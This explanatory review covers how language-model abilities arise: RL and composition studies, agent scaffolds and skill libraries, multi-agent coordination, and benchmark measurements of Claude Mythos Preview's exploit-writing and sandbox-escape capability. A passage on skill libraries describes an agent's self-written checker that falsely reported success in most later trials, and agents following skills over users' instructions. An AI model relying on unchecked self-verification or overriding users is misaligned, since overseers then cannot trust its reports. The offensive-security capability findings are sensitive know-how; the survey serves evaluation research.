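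The trained model learned to use these forms anyway. The base model could already write them, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Amplification alone doesn't easily explain this, because the training never rewarded these forms. The models also solved about 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, although they had never trained on puzzles of that length.

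Combinations of the same component skills can differ a good deal in difficulty, which the simple bound on failure rates leaves out. When the smallest model wrote four-number expressions whose main operation was division, it was right 88% of the time if the two sides were equally complex, 77% if the complicated part came first, and 61% if it came last, as in A/(B − C/D). To write that last expression, the model has to commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor.

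Better component skills can also produce a new ability because the success rates on a task's steps multiply, much as small gains on each token can produce a jump in fully correct answers. If a model's success rate on each of five independent steps rises from 30% to 70%, its chance of completing the whole task rises about 70-fold, from 0.24% to 16.8%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether models can combine simple skills into new ones, using four invented systems of rules. In one, a model combines the positions of three lettered wheels, so that A, C, Z and B, B, C make B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on single steps only, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time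 in eight. Their average success rate on those 22.6% was about 60%.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed within 2,000 attempts. Some of the gain may also come from learning the required format, since only the final answer in a box counted. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered.

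Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. *KARL* (2026), a report by the software company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching large collections of documents. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on biomedical reports, the best of the agent's two attempts scored higher than the best of the original model's 16. Databricks trained another version to identify people or things from scattered clues, and excluded questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained version solved 37.2% of these excluded questions at least once.

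Sixteen attempts are too few to support Databricks' conclusion that the agent gained abilities the original model lacked. A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time will usually fail it 16 times in a row, and might succeed on later attempts without any training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model was 8 points ahead at 16 attempts, but the base model caught up by 256.

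The KARL results are more useful for showing how one component skill can raise the performance of a whole system. When a search gets too long, the agent summarises its findings so far and continues from the summary. Databricks tested each combination of searcher and summariser:

| Searching | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 0.44 |
| Trained model | Original model | 0.46 |
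| Original model | Trained model | 0.54 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came from better summaries, although training rewarded only the final answer. The agent had learned what information it would need later.

Curriculum training takes a more direct approach to problems that a model can't solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort problems by how many attempts a model needs, up to a limit of 256. They choose ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it never solves, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions. They then train it with reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to its current level. They repeat this cycle three times.

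Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the original models failed to solve 538 test problems, and the trained models solved 226 of these. However, the trained models also failed on 38 problems that the original models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

These results come from reinforcement learning combined with a little distillation, so they don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights, scored 0% on its first attempts at AIME 2024, although DeepSeek's smallest distilled model had reached 28.9%. If the larger model's answers were cut off at a length limit or used the wrong format, training could have fixed that without improving its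 mathematics.

### When separate skills fail to combine

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) test when training on separate mathematical skills carries over to problems that need both. For example, they train a model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial, then ask it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The test has 40 types of problem in six areas. Programs generate the questions, so the researchers know which methods the training included.

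Reinforcement learning helped Qwen models most on harder versions of problems they had trained on, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one. It helped much less when they had to combine two methods, and hardly at all when a problem called for a different approach. In one such problem, the models count how many words can be made from a set of letters. The training problems are small enough to solve by listing every case, but the test problem requires deliberately overcounting and then subtracting the invalid words.

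Sun and colleagues chose combinations that require merging the two methods, not just running one after the other. This probably explains part of the difference from Yuan and colleagues' result, since f(g(x)) only requires applying g and then f. Sun and colleagues' test is also harder and less tidy than Countdown, where every solution uses the same four operations.

### The "Primitives and Paths" framework

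Qu argues that these studies disagree because they started from models in different states. A primitive is Qu's term for a component skill, and a path is a complete solution. The framework asks whether a model can do each step when told which step to take, and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. The answers lead to three regimes:

| Regime | Component skills | Complete solutions | Training that should help |
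|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Common enough to reward | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Reinforcement learning if some solutions occur, otherwise examples of combinations |
| Acquisition-limited | Missing or unreliable | Rare or absent | Mid-training, fine-tuning or distillation to supply the missing skills |

Qu measures component skills by the model's success rate on its weakest step, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. For complete solutions, Qu uses pass@k with the largest k the compute budget allows. A model that solves a task but fails the separate tests of its steps doesn't fit any regime. It may have found another method or memorised the answers, or the tests may be faulty.

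Qu tried the framework on three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 40712 gives 07124 and then 37124. Every test problem mixed the two operations in a sequence of two to four steps. Qu gave copies of each model different fine-tuning, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

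| Fine-tuning | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

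After separate training on F and G, all three models did each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the mixed problems in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models, because they never produced a correct solution to reward. Training on a hundred mixed examples was enough for them to start producing some. When a model's first attempt already succeeded most of the time, as with Qwen3 after 300 examples, reinforcement learning mainly made it succeed more consistently.

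Gemma's improvement from 0 to 47.6% without any mixed examples seems to contradict this. Qu found that before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for the training to work.

The framework explains much of the dispute. Yue, Zhang and their colleagues studied mathematics problems that base models could often solve with enough attempts, so they mostly saw reinforcement learning amplify existing skills. Yuan and colleagues taught their models the component skills but not how to combine them, which left room for reinforcement learning to build something new. OMEGA's failures could be cases where models had the component skills but combined them correctly too rarely to be rewarded.

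But Qu's experiments support only half of the framework. Whether the model ever produced a complete solution predicted the outcome well. The measure of component skills added little, and Qu acknowledges that it has not been shown to improve the prediction. It failed in one case, where models that had seen G only in mixed examples scored close to zero on G alone but used it correctly in some solutions.

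Qu's results also conflict with the multiplication argument. If a model does F and G almost perfectly, multiplying the success rates predicts that it will solve nearly every mixed problem, yet Qu's three models solved none. Wang and colleagues' models did gain multi-step abilities from single-step training, probably because they were larger, general-purpose models, most of which could already work through a problem in stages. Qu's small models, by contrast, had just trained heavily on one-step answers. If so, deciding which step comes next and carrying the result forward is a separate skill, and its success rate has to be included in the multiplication.

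### Preparing a base model for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning needs some correct solutions to start from, earlier training has to make the model able to produce them. Mid-training on worked reasoning, as in Olmo 3, would then serve this purpose as well as raising the base model's scores.

Qu cites several studies that support this. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four habits that help a model improve under reinforcement learning: checking its work, backtracking from dead ends, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the answer. Models without these habits improved less from the same training. A model that had stopped improving began to improve again after continued pre-training on text rich in these habits. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most with tasks near the limit of what a model could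 already do. When total computation was fixed, moving some of it from reinforcement learning to mid-training could improve results on new kinds of problems.

Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models with higher scores after fine-tuning sometimes performed worse than lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning. Pass@k with a large k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, predicted the final result much better. A model that has learned one reliable method may score well on its first attempt but produce little variety for reinforcement learning to build on.

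A base model passes on more than the abilities it shows on the first attempt. Its rare successes and working habits influence which abilities later training can easily develop, so two models with the same score may develop very differently. A developer who builds on someone else's base model inherits these possibilities but may not know about them.

They are also easy to miss in testing. Before reinforcement learning, Qu's Gemma model and the two Qwen models had failed all 150 test problems in all 64 attempts. An evaluator would have concluded from those scores that none of the three could do the task. After the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, both Qwen models still scored zero, while Gemma scored nearly 50%.

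## Abilities that come from tools, memory and several models together

DeepSeek-v4-flash is a text-only model and can't process images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, nevertheless had it control a simulated robot arm in cluttered scenes. It wrote programs that called one tool to outline a named object and another to measure depth, then worked out where the object was. On the hardest set of tasks it succeeded 23.1% of the time, while Gemini-3.6-flash, which can process images, managed 18.3%. Nobody retrained the model to do this. The ability came from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. (Many researchers call this a harness.)

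### One turn of the agent loop

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the basic loop of most agents: the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that sorts names in the wrong order:

1. The scaffold sends the model a text containing the request, a list of tools and the format for calling them.
2. The model writes a reply that asks for an action, such as running the program's tests. It produces only text, so nothing has happened yet.
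3. The scaffold checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command and records the output.
4. It adds the output to the text, shortening it if necessary, and sends everything back to the model. The text now includes an error message that points to the faulty line.
5. The model can also ask to save a note, such as how to start the tests. The scaffold can insert that note into later prompts, even in a new session.
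6. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

A model's weights stay the same on every turn, and only the text it reads changes. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) compare this to a shopping list, which doesn't improve a shopper's memory but lets them read the items instead of recalling them. Similarly, a model that can't predict what a program will do can run it and read the result.

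### What tools, notes, checking and time each add

Tools can lower a model's accuracy on some tasks. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy when it reasoned in words with its accuracy when it wrote a program for a computer to run. Writing programs raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.6% on questions about where a character in a story believes an object is, but lowered it from 74% to 41% on scheduling meetings. An older model, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 49.6% across five tasks when it reasoned in words and 38.8% when it ran in a loop with search tools.

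Memory has more consistent benefits, though they depend on what it contains. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on simulated household chores. Gemini scored 61.9 with a plain loop, 70.2 with lessons and examples from past tasks, and 91.0 with written procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.6 with the plain loop and 95.5 with the procedures. The procedures came from expert demonstrations, so part of the gain comes from the experts' knowledge. On simulated science experiments, lessons from past tasks slightly lowered Sonnet's score.

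A model that rarely solves a problem may still solve it at least once in many attempts, but the user benefits only if something can pick out the right answer. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of conflicting change requests for real software. It satisfied both requests in 62% of cases, which rose to 98%, at about three-quarters of the cost, when it could run the tests that would grade its work. This is close to an upper limit, because developers seldom have tests that capture exactly what they want. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that agents had roughly twice the odds of solving a coding task if they ran tests after their last edit. This may be partly because agents already close to a solution are more likely to finish with a test.

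Longer sessions help when a model takes a long time to reach its first success. In the robot experiments, agents wrote a control program, ran it, read what went wrong and revised it. Wang and colleagues compared one long session with the best of three fresh attempts, each a third as long. Averaged over five groups of tasks, the long session scored 14.5 to 31.9 points higher for four of the models, but only 2.9 points higher for GPT-5.6-sol, which usually first succeeded within the length of a short attempt. The largest gap was 66 points, for Claude Opus 5 on robots with hidden faults. It typically took 28 minutes to first succeed, and the short attempts ended after 20.

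### How agents store skills

An agent that works out a procedure normally loses it when the session ends, unless the scaffold stores it as a skill. Liang and colleagues describe the usual format as a folder containing a text file that gives the skill's name, a description of when to use it and the steps to follow. The folder may also hold scripts and templates. The scaffold first shows the model only the names and descriptions, and the model reads a skill's full instructions when that skill seems relevant.

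Lei and colleagues' method, ARISE, builds such a library from an agent's own successes:

1. It runs the agent on practice problems and keeps only the runs with correct answers.
2. A model labels each step by its purpose, such as checking an alibi in a murder mystery, and merges similar labels.
3. For each common type of step, the model reads up to five examples and writes a general procedure.
4. On new problems, the agent calls these procedures like tools, and a separate call to the model carries each one out.

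This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on the five tasks from 68.2% to 77.7%. When the agent instead read the same procedures as documents, its average fell to 66.1%, so how a scaffold delivers a skill can matter as much as the text. Like reinforcement learning, ARISE needs some successes to learn from. On a trip-planning task, the agent produced only two correct practice runs, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

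### Libraries that pass from one model to another

A skill library consists of text and code, so another model can use it immediately. Lei and colleagues gave a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the libraries that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. Its accuracy rose on all five tasks, by 10.7 to 32.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in judging whether basketball trades comply with league rules, where accuracy rose from 33.8% to 66.7%.

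A model using a library can outperform the model that wrote it. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-9B reached 98.5% on household chores with a library written by GPT-4o, which itself scored 96.3%. In the robot experiments, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on the hardest tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with one by Kimi-k3 and 60.6% with one by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol's library mostly recorded how to locate particular objects, whereas Kimi-k3's contained general routines for gripping objects.

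*EvoMoSkill* (2026) found that libraries developed for other models helped in all 18 combinations tested. A library developed for the model using it worked best, except with GPT-5.6-sol, so this advantage probably holds only when the model's own library is good.

Models do not reliably write useful skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 professional tasks. Skills chosen by human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Three of the combinations also wrote their own skills, and with these they scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. They wrote these skills before attempting the task, whereas ARISE draws on runs that have already succeeded. This difference may explain why ARISE's libraries help.

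Agents pass mistakes to later sessions along with skills. One Claude Opus 5 agent wrote a program to judge whether its robot had placed an object correctly. The program reported success in 699 later trials and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent had saved its verdict as a fact, and every later session inherited it. The run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the faulty program scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

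Libraries are therefore another way for one model to pass abilities to a later one. They involve no training or shared weights, so examining only the later model's weights and training data would not reveal them.

### Why skills help most in combination

Liang and colleagues also tested eight models on 159 tasks built from a network of community-written skills. Access to the skill barely helped on tasks that needed only one. The largest gains came on tasks that combined several skills, where each skill used the previous one's output, one result fed several skills, or several results fed one. Models gained the most on this last kind, called "fan-in" tasks.

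They explain that current models can already carry out most procedures in isolation, so the skills mainly help them coordinate the steps. This fits Qu's finding that small models could do two operations almost perfectly and still fail every problem that combined them. Written instructions can supply the missing plan without training. On the most complicated pattern, where the work splits and then rejoins, strong models improved a good deal with the skills, but some weaker ones got worse.

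The gains also depend on someone providing the right skills. When agents had to search a pool of more than 2,000 skills, they found the complete set for only about 19% of tasks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) similarly found that agents performed substantially worse as they had to do more of the choosing and searching themselves. When a skill made Liang and colleagues' agents less accurate, about 60% of the failures came from wrong or misleading content. In the other 40%, the agent followed the skill even though it conflicted with the user's instructions.

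### When many agents succeed

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of the company's agents solved a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. They proved that a smooth force can drive an initially still fluid to infinite speed in a finite time.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents launched. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The agents sent 2.7 million messages in all. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It later used its Codex agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form that a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's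 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

This doesn't show how much more the group could do than one agent. OpenAI didn't compare the group with a single agent given the same computing budget, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

### When two agents do worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and the software company SAP, tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working in its own copy of it. The agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

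Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but often failed to discuss what the code should do. The researchers read through 50 failures and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

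Each agent saw only its own half of the task, so the pair was also at a disadvantage in information. Mediratta and colleagues separated some of these factors in their test with Claude Opus 4.8:

| Arrangement | Both conflicting requests satisfied | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 |
| One agent, then the other | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
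| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, each given both requests | 56% | 2.74 |

Most of the loss disappeared when the second agent could see the first one's finished work, or when both agents knew both requests. In the latter case, though, the researchers told the agents to solve both problems together, so either one could have done most of the work. The researchers also chose requests whose separate solutions could not simply be merged, which makes the losses larger than they would be in most programming.

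Agents can coordinate well in other settings. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) found that agents did better than specialised methods in a cooperative cooking game but worse on most measures in the card game Hanabi. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains with up to 128 agents that shared short findings through a common store. It attributes the losses in earlier systems to agents having to read too much of each other's output.

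### How errors build up and how checking offsets them

Whether a group of agents helps or hurts depends largely on whether the task needs one success or needs every part to be right. The mathematics problem needed only one valid proof. If a checker can recognise a correct proof, extra agents work like extra attempts in pass@k, so if 100 independent agents each have a 1% chance of finding one, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The coding tasks needed every part to be right and the parts to fit together. Success rates then multiply, so 100 parts that are each 99% reliable all succeed only 37% of the time.

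The same multiplication applies to a single agent working through many steps. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

Now suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and makes the agent repeat any step it rejects. If e is the error rate and c the share of errors caught, the error rate among accepted steps is:

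e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.1%. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance of completing 1,000 rises to 36%. An imperfect checker therefore lets the agent complete about ten times as many steps with about the same reliability.

Voting can take the checker's place. Suppose the system keeps sampling answers to a step until one leads by k votes. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p, the wrong one wins with probability:

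1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 99% and k = 4, this is about one in 100 million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting on every step to solve a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake.

These formulas assume that errors are independent. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Kurni (2026) points out that agents working from the same faulty source may all repeat its error, so a large majority can result from a single mistake. Copies of one model are also likely to have the same weaknesses.

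The check also has to cover the whole result. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each of two agents the tests for its own request, the pair still succeeded only 38% of the time, because no test covered the two changes together. Coordination also uses resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the most elaborately structured teams needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

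### What this means for testing

A developer who tests a model in only one scaffold can underestimate it. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. In trials on a real robot, GPT-6-astra scored 41% when it wrote a program in advance and 88% when it chose each movement as it went, although this comparison involved few trials.

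The gap can also come from a poor connection between the scaffold and the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. It also warns that many reported differences are based on single runs, and finds that no scaffold is consistently best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends testing a model in several scaffolds as part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

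Safety-related behaviour can change with the scaffold too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well agents followed a bank's conduct rules. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules itself.

Testing models separately also misses what they can do together. Two models may each fail at a harmful task because each lacks a different part of what the task requires, while a system containing both has all of it. A test of that system doesn't cover what it can do after someone adds a tool, a skill library or another model, even if the original models' weights haven't changed.

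## Exploit-writing ability in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at attacking software. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw that leaves a program open to attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, was good at finding vulnerabilities but could hardly ever write a working exploit without help, whereas Mythos Preview often could.

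### Anthropic's account of where the ability came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to write exploits. They call its abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which would make them emergent.

The claim is about what Anthropic was aiming for, and the training data may still have included material about exploits. Researchers have published many accounts of past attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the model was trained on public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but it doesn't break the data down by subject.

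The claim also does not rule out closely related practice during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for making broken programs pass their tests learns to read unfamiliar code, run it, interpret the errors and try again, all of which are needed to write exploits. The system card's account of training mentions only "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It attributes the model's overall gains to advances by human researchers, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish.

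Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team improved the ability of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find and patch security flaws, while deliberately avoiding advanced exploitation. Some of that work may have carried over to Mythos Preview.

### From 2 exploits to 181

Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. In several hundred attempts to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

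The system card describes a formal version of this test with 250 trials, so 181 successes would be a rate of 72%. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that stops an attacker who takes over a program from reaching the rest of the computer. The successes were therefore not complete attacks on the browser.

Almost all of the working exploits also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview's full success rate fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the system card's charts. It still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, while Opus 4.6 did so in 7.6% and had no full successes. Much of the difference between Opus 4.6's 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview's 181 therefore came from two flaws that only the newer model could exploit reliably.

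Carlini and colleagues also compared the models on about 1,000 open-source projects. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it caused, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, more than twice as many as either of the other models, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten entry points, or about one in 700, while the other two models never did.

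### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

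A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint. It completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it access.

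AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, but AISI can't say by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test was too easy to find its limit.

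### Epoch AI's estimate

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index called the Cyber-ECI. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on this index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

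On this measure, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. The ability arrived early, but models were already heading toward it. Epoch AI also found that an earlier checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some commentators saw no great advance.

Several older benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models, so much of Mythos Preview's measured lead comes from newer ones. One of these, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 898 known flaws and two hours to exploit each, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

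### The less certain advance in finding flaws

Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for its models, and more searching can find more flaws even if the model is no better. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more searching, someone would have to give the old and new models the same budget and the same code to search.

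Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's work, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that some open-source models find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview.

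The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find, so this result is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would perform on ordinary software.

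In ExploitGym, agents sometimes broke into a target through a different flaw from the one they had been given. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times, which suggests that Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting a given flaw did not extend to finding other flaws.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

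### Component skills and hidden progress

An exploit works only if every step succeeds, so improvement in several component skills could produce a sudden rise in complete exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested this more directly than anyone else by recording how far each model got. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, with its defences switched on. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table counts the best result:

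| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 21 |
| Gained limited control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Gained control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did better at every stage after the first. It gained limited control with 35 flaws and completed exploits for 18 of them. GPT-5.5 gained limited control with 13, and at the same completion rate it would have finished about seven exploits. Better early steps therefore explain part of Mythos Preview's lead, and its ability to get past the sandbox explains much of the rest.

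Lee and Brumley say that once Mythos Preview has limited control, it is almost certain to gain control beyond the sandbox. By their own count, however, it did so for 21 of 35 flaws (60%), so the sandbox still stopped it fairly often.

The Firefox test also suggests that the component skills are separate. Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Based on a few of its runs, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 could identify the most promising flaws but couldn't exploit them, and so wasted effort on them until they were removed.

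A pass-or-fail score would have hidden much of this progress. Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 15.2% of the original Firefox trials, although it almost never produced a complete exploit. On AISI's company network, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, and complete attacks rose from none to three in ten.

Comparing only Anthropic's models also makes the advance look more sudden than it was. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 had already exploited 54 of ExploitGym's flaws, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6 and 120 for GPT-5.5. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, GPT-5.4 solved 3, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and Mythos Preview solved 45. The defences widened the relative gaps between the models, as one would expect if more steps had to succeed.

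Some of the jump remains even with partial credit. Seven of the eight other models in ExploitBench never got beyond the sandbox in the main test. That stage is itself pass or fail, so there may be gradual progress within it that nobody has measured. Still, a developer who had tracked the intermediate stages would have had some warning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude models first gained limited control inside the sandbox with Opus 4.6, the generation before Mythos Preview.

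### Whether better elicitation explains the gap

The evidence mostly suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage did not come only from its testers getting more out of it. In ExploitBench, all the models worked in the same simple loop of up to 300 turns. Reminders during the run raised the number of flaws that GPT-5.5 used to gain limited control from 13 to 22, but halved the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete any exploits with the reminders, and its total fell from 18 to 16. However, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software.

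Extra time would not have closed the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview either. Wang and colleagues gave both models up to six hours for each flaw. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. This fits Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview's greater autonomy contributed to its ability to write exploits.

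The ExploitGym comparison was not entirely even. Cheng and colleagues say that all the models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. The file might have helped Mythos Preview succeed on some tasks, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference from Opus 4.6.

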